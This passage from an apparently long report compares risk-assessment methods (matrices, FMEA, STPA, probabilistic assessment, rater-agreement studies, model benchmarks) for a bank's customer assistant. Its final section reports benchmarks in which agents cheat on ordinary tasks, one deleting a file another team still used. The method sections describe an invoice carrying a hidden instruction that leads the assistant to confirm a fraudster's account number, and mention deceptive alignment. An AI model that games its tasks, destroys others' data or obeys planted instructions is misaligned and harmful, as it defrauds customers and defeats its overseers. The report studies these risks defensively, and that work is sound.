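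Krisper would abandon matrices altogether for a quantitative approach. Assessors would estimate a plausible range for each input, simulate many possible outcomes, and plot the chance of exceeding each amount of loss. His research group was developing a tool of this kind, so he had a stake in the argument, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that. He also concedes that a team using quantitative methods can still forget an important factor, and may wait years to learn whether an estimate was right.

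Cox's milder conclusion is that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. For the bank, the easiest improvement would be to write the estimated probability and loss next to every score. A manager who sees "9%, $9 million" beside the 8 can notice the mistake and still have the convenience of the grid, but someone has to estimate the 9% first.

### Where the likelihood comes from

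For the assistant, the number of harms in a month depends on four quantities:

harms = replies × error rate × share not caught × share causing harm

Suppose 0.5% of the 200,000 replies are wrong, and that filters, employees or the customers themselves catch 80% of the wrong ones in time. Suppose also that 10% of the remaining errors harm someone:

200,000 × 0.005 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 20

The assistant sends 1,000 wrong replies, 200 of them escape notice, and 20 harm a customer.

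Even with this result, the team could enter almost any likelihood in its matrix. The chance that a given reply causes harm is 0.01%, which rates 1, while the chance of at least one harm in a month is practically 100%, which rates 5. Koessler and Schuett say that a likelihood scale should specify a time horizon. That removes the ambiguity, but with a horizon of a month, the rating would remain 5 even if the bank cut the number of harms from 20 a month to three, because the chance of at least one would still be 95%. For a system with this many users, the matrix needs to use the expected number of harms, because the chance that something goes wrong is always close to 100%.

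The team can know some of the four quantities much better than others. The number of replies comes from the system's records or, before launch, from the call centre's forecast. The error rate has to come from a realistic test of the whole assistant. A supplier's report of twelve serious errors last year would not help unless it also gave the number of replies. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) observe in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that records of AI failures rarely include how much the system was used, and that a count of failures without this is not a rate. They add that evidence about reliability expires when the model, the documents it searches or its tools change. The 0.5% figure therefore applies to only one version of the assistant.

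The share of errors caught is harder to measure, because an error that nobody notices leaves no record. The bank could plant known errors in a sample of replies and count how many its reviewers and filter stop. It could not ethically plant them in replies to real customers, so it would have to use interviews or a trial with volunteers to estimate the share that customers catch. The effort is worthwhile because small changes in the share caught matter. If it fell from 80% to 60%, the number of harms would double.

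The team will probably know least about the share of uncaught errors that cause harm. Complaints give a lower limit at best, since a customer who never learns the correct fee has no reason to complain. The bank could take a sample of wrong replies and check what those customers did next, such as whether they went into overdraft the following day. It would also have to decide whether a wasted hour or a missed discount counts as harm.

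If the true error rate, the share of errors not caught and the share causing harm could each be half or double the estimate, the result could be anywhere from 2.5 to 160 harms a month. The calculation is still worth doing because, unlike a score of "likelihood: 3", it gives the team a range and shows which measurements would narrow it.

### When errors come together

An average of 20 harms a month is easiest to interpret if the errors are independent, meaning one wrong reply doesn't make another more likely. The monthly number would then stay between 12 and 29 in about 19 months out of 20, and the bank could staff its complaints desk for that range.

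A language model's errors are often not independent. Suppose the bank raises its overdraft fee, the tariff store keeps the old figure, and 2,000 customers ask about the fee that month. All 2,000 replies are wrong, and the filter passes them because it checks each figure against the same outdated store. If customers don't notice and 10% of them suffer a loss, one cause has produced 200 harms. A year with four harms in each of eleven months and 196 in the other has the same monthly average as a year with 20 every month, but the bank would need to prepare for it quite differently. Statisticians call this excess variation overdispersion, and Pan and colleagues list it among the difficulties of analysing AI failures in use.

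A control is also weaker when its errors share a cause with the errors it is meant to catch. Suppose the bank has a copy of the same model check every reply and expects the copy to miss 10% of errors, or 100 of every 1,000 wrong replies. If 600 of those 1,000 errors come from a misconception that the copy shares, it will miss all 600 and perhaps 40 of the other 400. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and conclude that engineers cannot simply multiply the reliabilities of the parts to get the reliability of the whole system.

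The same dependence can connect organisations that have never dealt with each other. Fifty banks might use one supplier's model, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more banks fail in the same year is about one in 20 million. If a faulty update from the supplier is the only cause, the chance that all 50 fail at once is 2%. Each bank would enter 2% in its own matrix in both cases, so only someone who looks across the banks, such as a supervisor or an insurer, could see the difference.

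An error rate measured on a random sample of customers' questions is of little use for predicting how often attacks will succeed. If a hidden sentence in an invoice works once in a hundred attempts, a fraudster who tries 300 variants has a 95% chance of at least one success. He can then send the successful variant to thousands of customers, and the error rate on those invoices will be far above 1%. The number of attacks depends on what fraudsters expect to earn and how quickly the bank reacts, which the bank can't learn by testing the model. Koessler and Schuett suggest rating vulnerability instead of likelihood when likelihood is too uncertain. This suits the invoice attack, because the bank can test whether hidden sentences work even though it can't know how many people will try them.

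### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers in other industries use methods that start with how a system can fail and produce a score later, if at all. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of the oldest. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) mentions its use in military technology from the 1940s and in the Apollo programme. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), analysts list a system's functions or a process's steps, identify how each could go wrong, and then find the cause and impact of each failure. Part of an FMEA for the bank's assistant might look like this:

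| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the fee | Returns last year's figure | An employee updates the store by hand | The customer relies on a wrong fee | Automatic update from the official tariff |
| Write the reply | States a fee that is not in the tariff | The model produces likely text, true or not | The customer relies on a wrong fee | Filter that blocks unknown figures |
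| Read an uploaded invoice | Follows a hidden instruction | The model cannot reliably tell instructions from other content | The customer pays a fraudster | No confirmation of account numbers |
| Check the reply | Passes a wrong figure | The filter uses the same out-of-date store | The error reaches the customer | Comparison with a separate copy of the tariff |

The cause column is the best reason to use the method. A team has to name a cause, so it cannot finish a row by writing "accuracy", and two rows with the same effect can lead to different controls because their causes differ. The bank's staff could fill in much of the table in a day or two if the group includes someone who knows how the tariff store works and someone who knows how language models fail.

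The supplier's model is the hardest part to analyse. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and study how often each fails, but Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that a modern neural network doesn't divide into parts this way. The bank would have to treat the whole model as one component and list the failures that appear in its output. Koessler and Schuett left out techniques designed for hardware reliability when they chose methods for advanced AI, though they thought these might become more relevant later.

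The main objection to FMEA is that analysts examine one component at a time. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it as a bottom-up analysis of component failures, but some accidents happen when no component has obviously failed. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair. They propose extending FMEA for AI to cover four levels: technical components, the working loop in which a system acts and checks itself, the conduct of agents, and networks and governance. This answers part of the objection, but analysts still have to think of the combinations that matter.

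FMEA can also use the same arithmetic as the matrix. Many teams rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings into a "risk priority number". Krisper criticises this product for the same reason as other products of ordinal ratings, and asks why a hazard should count as less severe because someone can detect it. The second criticism goes a little too far. Detection doesn't change the hazard, but it reduces the risk when it comes early enough to prevent harm, as when the bank catches 80% of wrong replies.

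For unfamiliar failures, the ratings may have no data behind them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) illustrates the method with deceptive alignment, in which training rewards a model for output that tricks its human reviewers. It rates severity as catastrophic, detection as extremely low, and occurrence as "low but non-zero". That last rating is honest, but it would fit a chance of one in ten thousand as well as one in twenty. The description of the cause and effect is more useful than any number a team could calculate from the ratings.

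### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) addresses accidents that arise from interactions. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it from the idea that safety is a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. Analysts work through four steps, which Rismani and colleagues adapted for AI.

1. They define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system. If the assistant can edit lists of payees, one loss is a customer's money going to a fraudster.
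2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back. The assistant proposes a change to the list, an employee approves it, and the payment software carries it out.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because someone fails to take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it too early or too late, or stops too soon or continues too long. Here, the employee might approve a payee from a forged invoice.
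4. They work out why that could happen. The employee may see only the assistant's summary of the invoice, which the hidden sentence has altered.

The analysis leads to a requirement for an independent check, such as calling the payee on a number the bank already holds. A list of broken components could easily omit this scenario, because the software displays the summary correctly and the employee follows the procedure. This is why STPA is attractive for AI systems that act through people and other software.

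Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three systems: a linear model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that doses insulin, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the steps carried over with some changes. For example, a component's role could shift. A warning system nominally helps the doctor, but if a hospital requires doctors to use it, it effectively controls part of their work. They also found scenarios that conventional STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what the system can do while the safeguards stay the same. A bank whose supplier replaces the model several times a year is likely to face such scenarios.

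The study shows that skilled analysts can apply STPA to AI. The lead author carried out the analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that analysts find more hazards with STPA than with a less demanding method. According to Koessler and Schuett, STPA's inventors claim that it identifies more causes than other techniques, while others think it may find different causes rather than additional ones.

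The main obstacle to using STPA is the effort it takes. The lead author met two researchers every month for eight months to study the insulin system, and held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people for the image generators. The three cases required nine control diagrams. An analyst also needs access to the people who build and run the system, which the bank's supplier may not grant. Koessler and Schuett recommend starting with a simpler technique and keeping STPA for complicated problems.

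*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies the method's cost, rather than its value, as the main limit on its use, and presents a tool that uses language models to do some of the work. The researchers then applied STPA to the tool. The hazards they found included a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report that is emailed while validation errors remain unresolved. A bank that automated its hazard analysis this way could introduce the hidden-instruction problem into the assessment meant to detect it.

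### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

STPA produces safety requirements but not the estimate of likelihood a team needs to compare the invoice attack with wrong fees. Probabilistic risk assessment, long established in nuclear power and aerospace, estimates likelihood by splitting an accident into a chain of events. Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted it for AI. Assessors using their method go through a taxonomy of a system's capabilities, knowledge, points of access and possible areas of impact, build scenarios that lead from these to a harm, and estimate how likely each step is once the previous steps have occurred.

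For the invoice attack, the bank might estimate that customers upload 200 forged invoices with hidden instructions a year, that the assistant confirms the false account number in 10% of cases, that half the customers who receive a confirmation pay, and that the bank fails to recover 60% of those payments:

200 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 6 unrecovered payments a year

The one-half figure must describe customers who have just seen the assistant confirm the number, since customers in general might be more suspicious. Using conditional probabilities lets the team account for how one event changes the chance of the next, which it would miss if it multiplied general averages.

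This approach lets people challenge each number separately. The security officer can test the 10% by planting sentences in sample invoices, and the fraud department may already know the recovery rate. Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to record their evidence and assumptions at every step. If red teamers bypass a safety filter in 30% of attempts, for example, assessors would consider how closely the test resembled the scenario and enter the result as partial evidence. When team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and then keep the highest estimate that is still well justified.

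The framework asks assessors to choose levels rather than exact probabilities where data are scarce. It has nine likelihood levels, which go down to odds below one in a trillion, and six severity levels. A workbook converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9, so the method still ends in a risk matrix. Its advantage over the bank's matrix is the documented reasoning behind each cell. But its scales suit rare catastrophes better than everyday errors. The top likelihood level covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, so six frauds a year and 60 would both belong there. The report card shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, which keeps the worst scenario visible but does not add up many moderate ones.

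An estimate made by multiplying guesses can look more scientific than it is. If each of the three shares in the invoice calculation is too low by a factor of 1.5, the true number of unrecovered payments is about 20, not six. Missing a scenario is a worse error, because that scenario then adds nothing to the total. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for unprecedented events are subjective, hard to validate and not perfectly reproducible, and that a thorough assessment takes considerable expertise and time. They leave it to future research to model failures that affect several AI systems at once. When they published the framework, experts had reviewed it favourably, but the workbook was still in initial user testing, so there was no record of how accurate its estimates were.

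The bank would get more of this feedback than a company that assesses catastrophes. Within a few months of launch, it could compare its estimate of six unrecovered payments a year with the cases its fraud department had recorded, and correct the least accurate step in the chain. It could check and correct its estimate for wrong fees even sooner, because it has thousands of replies a week to sample.

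## Experiments on applying the frameworks

Before launch, the bank has no fraud records or sampled replies to correct its estimates, so its assessment depends on the people who carry it out. They have to assign the right risk level, think of the harms that matter, rate them sensibly and get the result to someone who can act on it. Researchers have run experiments on each of these steps, but seldom on more than one at a time.

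### Employees who classified their own systems

Assigning a risk level under the EU AI Act should be one of the easier steps, because the law determines which questions to answer. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) built a web tool that takes users through those questions, and two legal experts checked it. The researchers, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, tested it with 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven employees each classified an AI system from their own work while at least two members of the research team watched. The other 67 used a later version alone, and the tool recorded which kinds of help they opened.

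Many users had trouble with the law's vocabulary, starting with the term "AI system." "Safety component" caused more trouble because the EU's machinery rules define it differently, so an engineer who knows that definition can misclassify a system without noticing. To answer the hardest question, which concerned Annex I, users had to know whether their product needed an outside conformity check under any of the 20 other EU laws the annex refers to. In the unobserved group, 21 of 67 people reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned this one.

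Other errors came from misreading the question. When the tool listed prohibited practices, several participants answered based on how somebody could misuse their system, although the question was about intended use. At the bank, a cautious product manager might reason that a supervisor could use the assistant's transcripts to guess call centre employees' emotions. She would tick that practice and conclude that the assistant was illegal. Thinking this way would help her with Article 9, which requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse.

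People opened definitions and worked examples most often, and the original legal text helped least. Only six of the 67 opened an expert's contact details, yet in the questionnaire afterwards users valued the availability of an expert most highly. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that an expert is very useful to people who get stuck and irrelevant to the rest. Participants also answered more confidently when their system had a clear purpose than when it had many functions or was still in development. Only half of the observed participants who completed a follow-up questionnaire felt confident using the tool without help.

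The study shows where people hesitate, but Schnitzer and colleagues do not report what share of the 78 classifications was correct. Some users continued with an answer they were unsure about. Even then, the tool gives a definite result, and a manager who sees only "limited risk" has no reason to question it. Participants liked having a text field for justifying their answers, and the bank could easily add one to its own form.

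### What filling in a form changes

The bank can't tell from the risk level which customers the assistant could harm, or how. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tried three impact assessment forms in an 80-minute online class with 38 university students. One was an earlier version of Canada's questionnaire, and the others came from Microsoft and the US CIO Council, a body of federal technology executives. The students worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager and one or two user representatives at a company with a lifelike video chatbot. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose version, and the others one that conducts first interviews with job applicants.

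The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise. Half changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, the developers most urgently needed to address. On five-point scales, their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, while their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. They also assigned machine learning experts more responsibility for dealing with harm (4.50, up from 4.24). After the exercise, more of them proposed specific countermeasures, such as a way to check whether a recording is real.

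The students' new concerns often matched the form they had used. Five students who had used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping among their main concerns afterwards, and nobody who had used another form did. Several students with the US form became concerned about children, and only that form has a question about people under 18. This is some of the better evidence that a framework's wording matters. A bank that adds a question about instructions hidden in customers' files will probably get more answers about them than one whose form has a box marked "security". The danger is that a team may take a form's list of harms as complete.

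The students found that yes-or-no questions left no room for nuance, and that answers to open questions depended on the respondent's imagination. Users of the Canadian form did not understand how it scored their answers, and one wanted to see which other answers would lower the score. A team with that information could change its answers to lower its score without making the system any safer. Another student noticed that a team could satisfy many of the mitigation questions by having an in-house procedure, whatever it contained. All three forms suited the general-purpose chatbot poorly because many of the answers depended on what people would use it for.

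Johnson and Heidari did not run significance tests, and they describe their numbers as suggestive. The study also had no group that discussed the chatbot without a form, so an hour of talking about harm with teammates could explain part of the change. No one checked whether the students' concerns were better founded afterwards. The students knew little about the imaginary product, and real teams also know little about a system when they assess it at an early stage.

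### Whether raters agree on likelihood and severity

Once a team has listed possible harms, it has to rate them. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) provides an unusually large set of such ratings, though its main purpose was to test a tool that helps people who write prompts for AI applications think of possible harms. The 42 participants, all from Google, produced 895 distinct harms for four applications: an email summarizer, an article summarizer, a toxicity classifier and a maths tutor.

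Seven people then rated the harms, with three raters per harm. Four had co-written the paper and three were industry researchers, and all had experience with responsible AI. They could see the application's prompt and context, but not which tool the participant had used. They used a four-point scale to rate how much they agreed that "this harm is likely to occur for this stakeholder" and that it would affect the stakeholder severely.

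Agreement between raters was barely above chance, with an average kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. (A figure caption in the paper gives 0.11 and 0.10.) For severity, kappa for individual pairs of raters ranged from −0.23 to 0.31. One participant wrote that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation. The three raters gave this harm 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood and 1, 3 and 4 for severity. Multiplying these ratings, as in a risk matrix, would give scores of 1, 12 and 12 out of 16, so the harm's priority would depend on who rated it.

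The wording probably contributed to the disagreement. The raters had no time horizon, number of users or definition of a severe effect, so one could think of a single email and another of a year's emails from millions of people, and both could be right. The entries also varied in detail. One entry for the email summarizer read only "Prompt injection attack", so each rater had to imagine who would attack and what the attacker would gain. Its likelihood ratings were 3, 1 and 3. Wang and colleagues put more emphasis on the raters' different backgrounds and experiences, and doubt that more or better raters would solve the problem. Their study can't separate these explanations, because nobody rated the same harms with a more precise question.

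The ratings were less scattered than a kappa of 0.14 might suggest. Wang and colleagues publish a sample that includes 21 harms from the email summarizer, and 43 of the 63 likelihood ratings for those harms were a 3, meaning "agree". Raters who mostly choose the same answer often match by chance, and kappa corrects for chance matches. But the ratings did little to show which harms were more likely than others, which a governance team needs to know to set priorities.

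Later studies found everything from poor to very high agreement. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI replies about mental health. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. It was 0.27 overall and 0.16 for the likelihood of harm. A common remedy is to average several raters. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

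R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.161, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.37, and a panel would need eight raters to pass 0.6, the study's threshold for good reliability. Averaging works best when raters make random errors. These experts disagreed systematically because they followed different clinical approaches, so an average could hide a dispute that someone ought to settle. The bank could face the same problem if its lawyer always rates complaints as severe and its product manager never does.

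*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reported much better agreement. Five people rated each possible impact of two AI systems, and Kendall's W, which measures how similarly raters rank a set of items, was 0.71. Five raters answering at random would score about 0.2 on this measure, compared with about zero on kappa. A W of 0.71 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.64 between pairs of raters. Agreement may have been higher because the researchers had told the teams to describe each risk specifically enough for a developer to act on it. For example, "mental health" was too vague, but a "sycophantic" relationship with a chatbot was acceptable.

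The highest agreement figure comes from a computer security study, *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), in which eight raters scored 25 threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Pairs of raters gave exactly the same rating 92% of the time. They used a detailed rubric that draws on CVSS, a standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. CVSS divides severity into narrower questions, such as what access an attacker needs, and two specialists can often agree on the answers from a description of the system. The bank's team could rate the invoice attack this way more easily than the harm from a confusing reply.

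| Study | Items rated | Raters per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 895 harms from four AI applications | 3 | Weighted kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity |
| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | AI replies about mental health | 3 | Intraclass correlation of 0.16 for likelihood of harm |
| Govers and colleagues | Impacts of two AI systems | 5 | Kendall's W of 0.71 |
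| *Beyond the Mandate* | 25 threats to a payment protocol | 8 | 92% exact matches between pairs |

These numbers are not on a common scale, and the 92% is not corrected for chance agreement. The same ratings can also yield quite different kappas. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters judged the feasibility of seven governance mechanisms. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally, and 0.63 or 0.74 under two methods that penalize small disagreements less. With so few items, the plain count of five out of seven is easier to interpret.

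The security result suggests that a detailed rubric helps, but the study did not include raters who worked without one. A team can make its questions more precise without waiting for better evidence. For example, the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimated the probability of different severities of harm over five years under two described scenarios. The bank could specify a period of one year, 200,000 replies a month and the controls it plans to have at launch.

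### Tools, training and experience

If untrained assessors identify and rate risks poorly, the bank could give them better tools or hire people with more experience. The evidence is better for tools. *Privy* (2025) reports an experiment with 24 people who work on AI products but are not privacy experts. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a tool in which a language model suggests risks, and half to a worksheet with the same steps. Each participant assessed one of two imaginary products, and 13 privacy experts rated the resulting reports without knowing which method had produced them.

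The experts rated the reports from the language model group higher on every criterion. On a six-point scale, where 3 means "slightly disagree" and 4 means "slightly agree", the group's risks scored 5.09 for relevance, against 4.06 for the worksheet group. The proposed measures scored 4.37 and 3.35 for whether they would address the risks, so even for the better group, the experts only slightly agreed that the plans would work. The participants were more confident, and across both groups they considered their own plans effective for 56 of the 72 risks. They also found the two versions about equally useful, so those with the worksheet apparently did not notice that it had helped them less.

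The experts in this experiment were partly rating text that a language model had suggested, so the reports don't show whether the participants had learned anything. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by asking participants to list harms without help, use a tool, and then list harms for a similar application, again without help. Those who used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on average the second time, and those who used a simpler version listed 3.0 more. A third group used a document that combined Microsoft's guidance on harm with a published list of harm types, and listed no more than before. Each group had only 14 people. The second list came immediately after the tool, so the effect may fade.

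The average likelihood and severity of the harms did not change in any group, but the raters agreed so little that a real change would have been hard to detect. The tools also affected where participants started their analysis. Before using them, most began with how the application could fail, for instance by producing a wrong summary. Afterwards, more began with who would use it and for what purpose. This helps a team notice customers it had overlooked. But the team assessing the bank's assistant also needs someone to ask why the fee would be wrong, which a longer list of affected people does not explain.

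Govers and colleagues tested a language model tool with whole teams. For a chatbot companion, teams with the tool listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80, and raters found the first group's risks more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5). The differences were small for a system that helps allocate donated kidneys, with 46 risks against 42 and plausibility ratings of 3.70 against 3.65. The researchers had chosen the chatbot as an example of limited risk under the EU AI Act and the kidney system as an example of high risk, so the tool helped less with the system that the Act regulates more strictly.

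That comparison rests on ten workshops, with three teams using the tool and three working without it on the chatbot, and two of each on the kidney system. One unusually talkative team could affect the result. The raters worked in law or AI engineering and used AI regularly, but the researchers did not select them for knowledge of transplants, so the raters might have missed a good point about kidneys. The researchers also noticed that the tool's suggestions mostly concerned the model's capabilities, while people thought more about long-term and systemic effects. One participant said that team members became less critical of the suggestions when time was short, which is also likely to happen in a governance team close to a launch.

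None of these experiments trained one group of assessors and compared it with an untrained group, so the value of training is still mostly a guess. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared security professionals with different amounts of experience. More experienced professionals tended to assign higher risk ratings, and language models generally assigned lower ratings than the professionals. The more experienced professionals may recognize dangers that others miss, or they may be more pessimistic. Only a record of what later went wrong could distinguish the two. Until then, the bank should at least write down who rated each risk, because replacing an experienced security officer with a junior one could lower the score of an unchanged system.

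### NIST's framework in a simulated lender

A correct rating achieves little if the person who made it cannot act on it. Simons and Broniatowski (2026) examined this problem in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* by having a language model, GPT-5.5, play four roles at a consumer lender: a top executive, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager and the owner of the AI system. In each role, GPT-5.5 applied NIST's framework to either a conventional statistical model that scores loan risk or a language-model assistant for the employees who decide on loans.

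Each role also faced three problems: a poorly justified refusal, an apparent disadvantage for a protected group, and employees who had gradually come to rely too much on the system. The four roles, two systems and three problems made 24 combinations. Simons and Broniatowski collected five responses for each, and a language model scored all 120 with a fixed rubric.

According to the scorer, every response showed an understanding of the role and turned the framework into suitable local work. The differences came later.

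| Result | Conventional scoring model | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The framework fully fitted the system | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| The work improved the organisation's ability to govern the system | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| The work would plausibly reduce risk | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

A framework fully fitted a system only if the system's purpose was clear, its actual use matched the intended one, and the risks and remedies lay within the part of the organisation the framework was governing. A scoring model has thresholds, validation results and overrides that a lender can monitor, but the assistant's risks also come from how employees read its summaries and write up their decisions. In the over-reliance problem, the framework fully fitted the assistant in 16 of 20 responses. The simulated staff could describe the over-reliance, but none of the 20 responses gave a plausible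 way to reduce the risk.

Results differed even more by role. The scorer checked whether a warning reached someone with the power to act and whether a decision came back to the people who had to carry it out. Top executives met both conditions in 30 of 30 responses, business-line executives in 19, middle managers in six and system owners in three. Simons and Broniatowski caution that the executives had more authority but did not reason better. The system owners were closer to the daily use in which problems first appear.

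Both the actors and the scorer in this study were language models, so the result is a hypothesis about organisations that nobody has yet observed in one. The model was given the framework and a description of its role, but had no colleagues to persuade or deadlines to meet. The executives' advantage also comes partly from the design, because the rubric rewards a connection to authority, which executives already have. The paper reports very small p-values, but these only show that GPT-5.5 answers such prompts consistently. Collecting more responses would make them smaller without adding any lenders to the sample. Since every prompt included NIST's framework, the study can't show whether the simulated staff would have done better or worse without it.

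Other research gives reasons to be careful about using a language model as scorer. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), language models that judged medical replies agreed fairly well on categories with recognizable wording, such as dosages, but poorly on overconfident statements, which require more judgement. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), 45 workers rated the plausibility of risk scenarios for their own jobs at 4.03 out of 5, while a language model rated its larger set at 4.81. Simons and Broniatowski used only one scorer for a similar judgement, whether a measure would "plausibly" reduce risk. They describe the scoring as a diagnostic aid that still needs validation, and suggest repeating the test with people and several raters.

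The bank can test the hypothesis internally in an afternoon. The team can ask the employee who updates the tariff store whom she would call if she found an old overdraft fee in it on a Friday evening, whether that person may switch off the assistant, and how long it would take. The assistant sends about 1,000 replies about fees a day, so if nobody with authority answers until Monday, many customers could be told the wrong fee even if the risk register lists the risk correctly.

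### Agreement, accuracy and effect

These designs are good at finding weak points in an assessment. They show which legal terms confuse people, which questions lead people to list a harm, and which kinds of rating depend on the rater. Random assignment, as in the Privy experiment, also lets researchers attribute a difference in the reports to the tool. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a tool that matches new products with past incidents. Its 21 users reported changes in their assessments, but the study had no comparison group, so the researchers could not attribute these changes to the tool alone.

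Accuracy is harder to establish, because experts can agree on a list of risks and still put them in the wrong order. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of risks with a ranking from incident records and finds a weighted kappa of only 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), so the match could be no better than chance. Incident records also have gaps, so the experts' ranking is not necessarily the wrong one. The other experiments mostly used imaginary products or early ideas, and none followed a system into use to see whether the predicted harms occurred.

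A more informative experiment would give many teams the same description of a system whose failures the researchers already know. Only half the teams would use a framework. The researchers would count the known failures each team found and check whether the teams ranked them alike. Suppose 40% of teams would spot the hidden instruction in an invoice without a framework and 70% would with one. The researchers would need about 40 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference at the usual 5% significance level. With four people per team and one day per assessment, the experiment would take 320 person-days, which may explain why so many studies use students, short sessions or simulated staff.

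The bank cannot run such an experiment, but it can find out where its own staff disagree. The lawyer, the product manager and the security officer could each estimate a probability and a loss for the same ten risks before they meet. If one puts the yearly chance of a successful invoice attack at 1% and another at 30%, they should find out what each had in mind before anyone enters a number in the form.

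## What tests of models add to a risk assessment

If the bank's lawyer and security officer disagree about how often the assistant will invent a fee, they can ask it a few hundred questions and count the wrong answers. They can also look up results from independent firms, which test the leading models and often publish within days of a release. These results differ greatly between models that a framework would treat alike.

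### Large differences under one heading

In NIST's Generative AI Profile, a false statement by any model counts as confabulation. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures one cause of such statements, the tendency to guess. It asks factual questions on a broad range of topics and sorts the results into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, where the model declines to answer. As Artificial Analysis (2025) defines it, the hallucination rate ignores the correct answers:

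hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

In late October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. Differences in effort (how much a model reasons before it answers) may explain part of the gap, because Carbon ran at high effort and the Anthropic and OpenAI models ran at maximum effort.

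A hallucination rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are false. The firm also publishes a score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. For three of the models, we can use the score and the hallucination rate to work out roughly what the model did with every 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
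| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives the most correct answers and also the most wrong ones. The best model for the bank depends on how much a wrong answer costs compared with an unanswered question, which the assistant would pass to an employee. On these figures, Carbon is cheaper than Opus once a wrong answer costs about 1.6 times as much as an unanswered question, and Argon is cheaper than Carbon from about five times. If passing a question to an employee costs 4 euros and quoting a wrong fee costs 30 euros, the ratio is 7.5 and Argon is the cheapest. The figures come from general knowledge questions, so the bank would have to repeat the calculation with its own counts, but the example shows that a governance team can supply the costs, which the testers can't.

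A low rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly, because a model that declines to answer nearly every question also does well on this measure. In September, on an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in the very small model MiniCPM5-1B.

A high overall ranking is an even poorer guide to how often a model guesses. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in the firm's Intelligence Index despite a hallucination rate of 59%. Avoiding hallucinations counts for only 5% of that index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If that part of the score is 100 minus the hallucination rate, cutting the rate from 59% to 4% would raise the index score by less than three points.

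The gap is even wider for cheating, a form of specification gaming. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results for 20 models, ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so the bank can't judge a model by its supplier.

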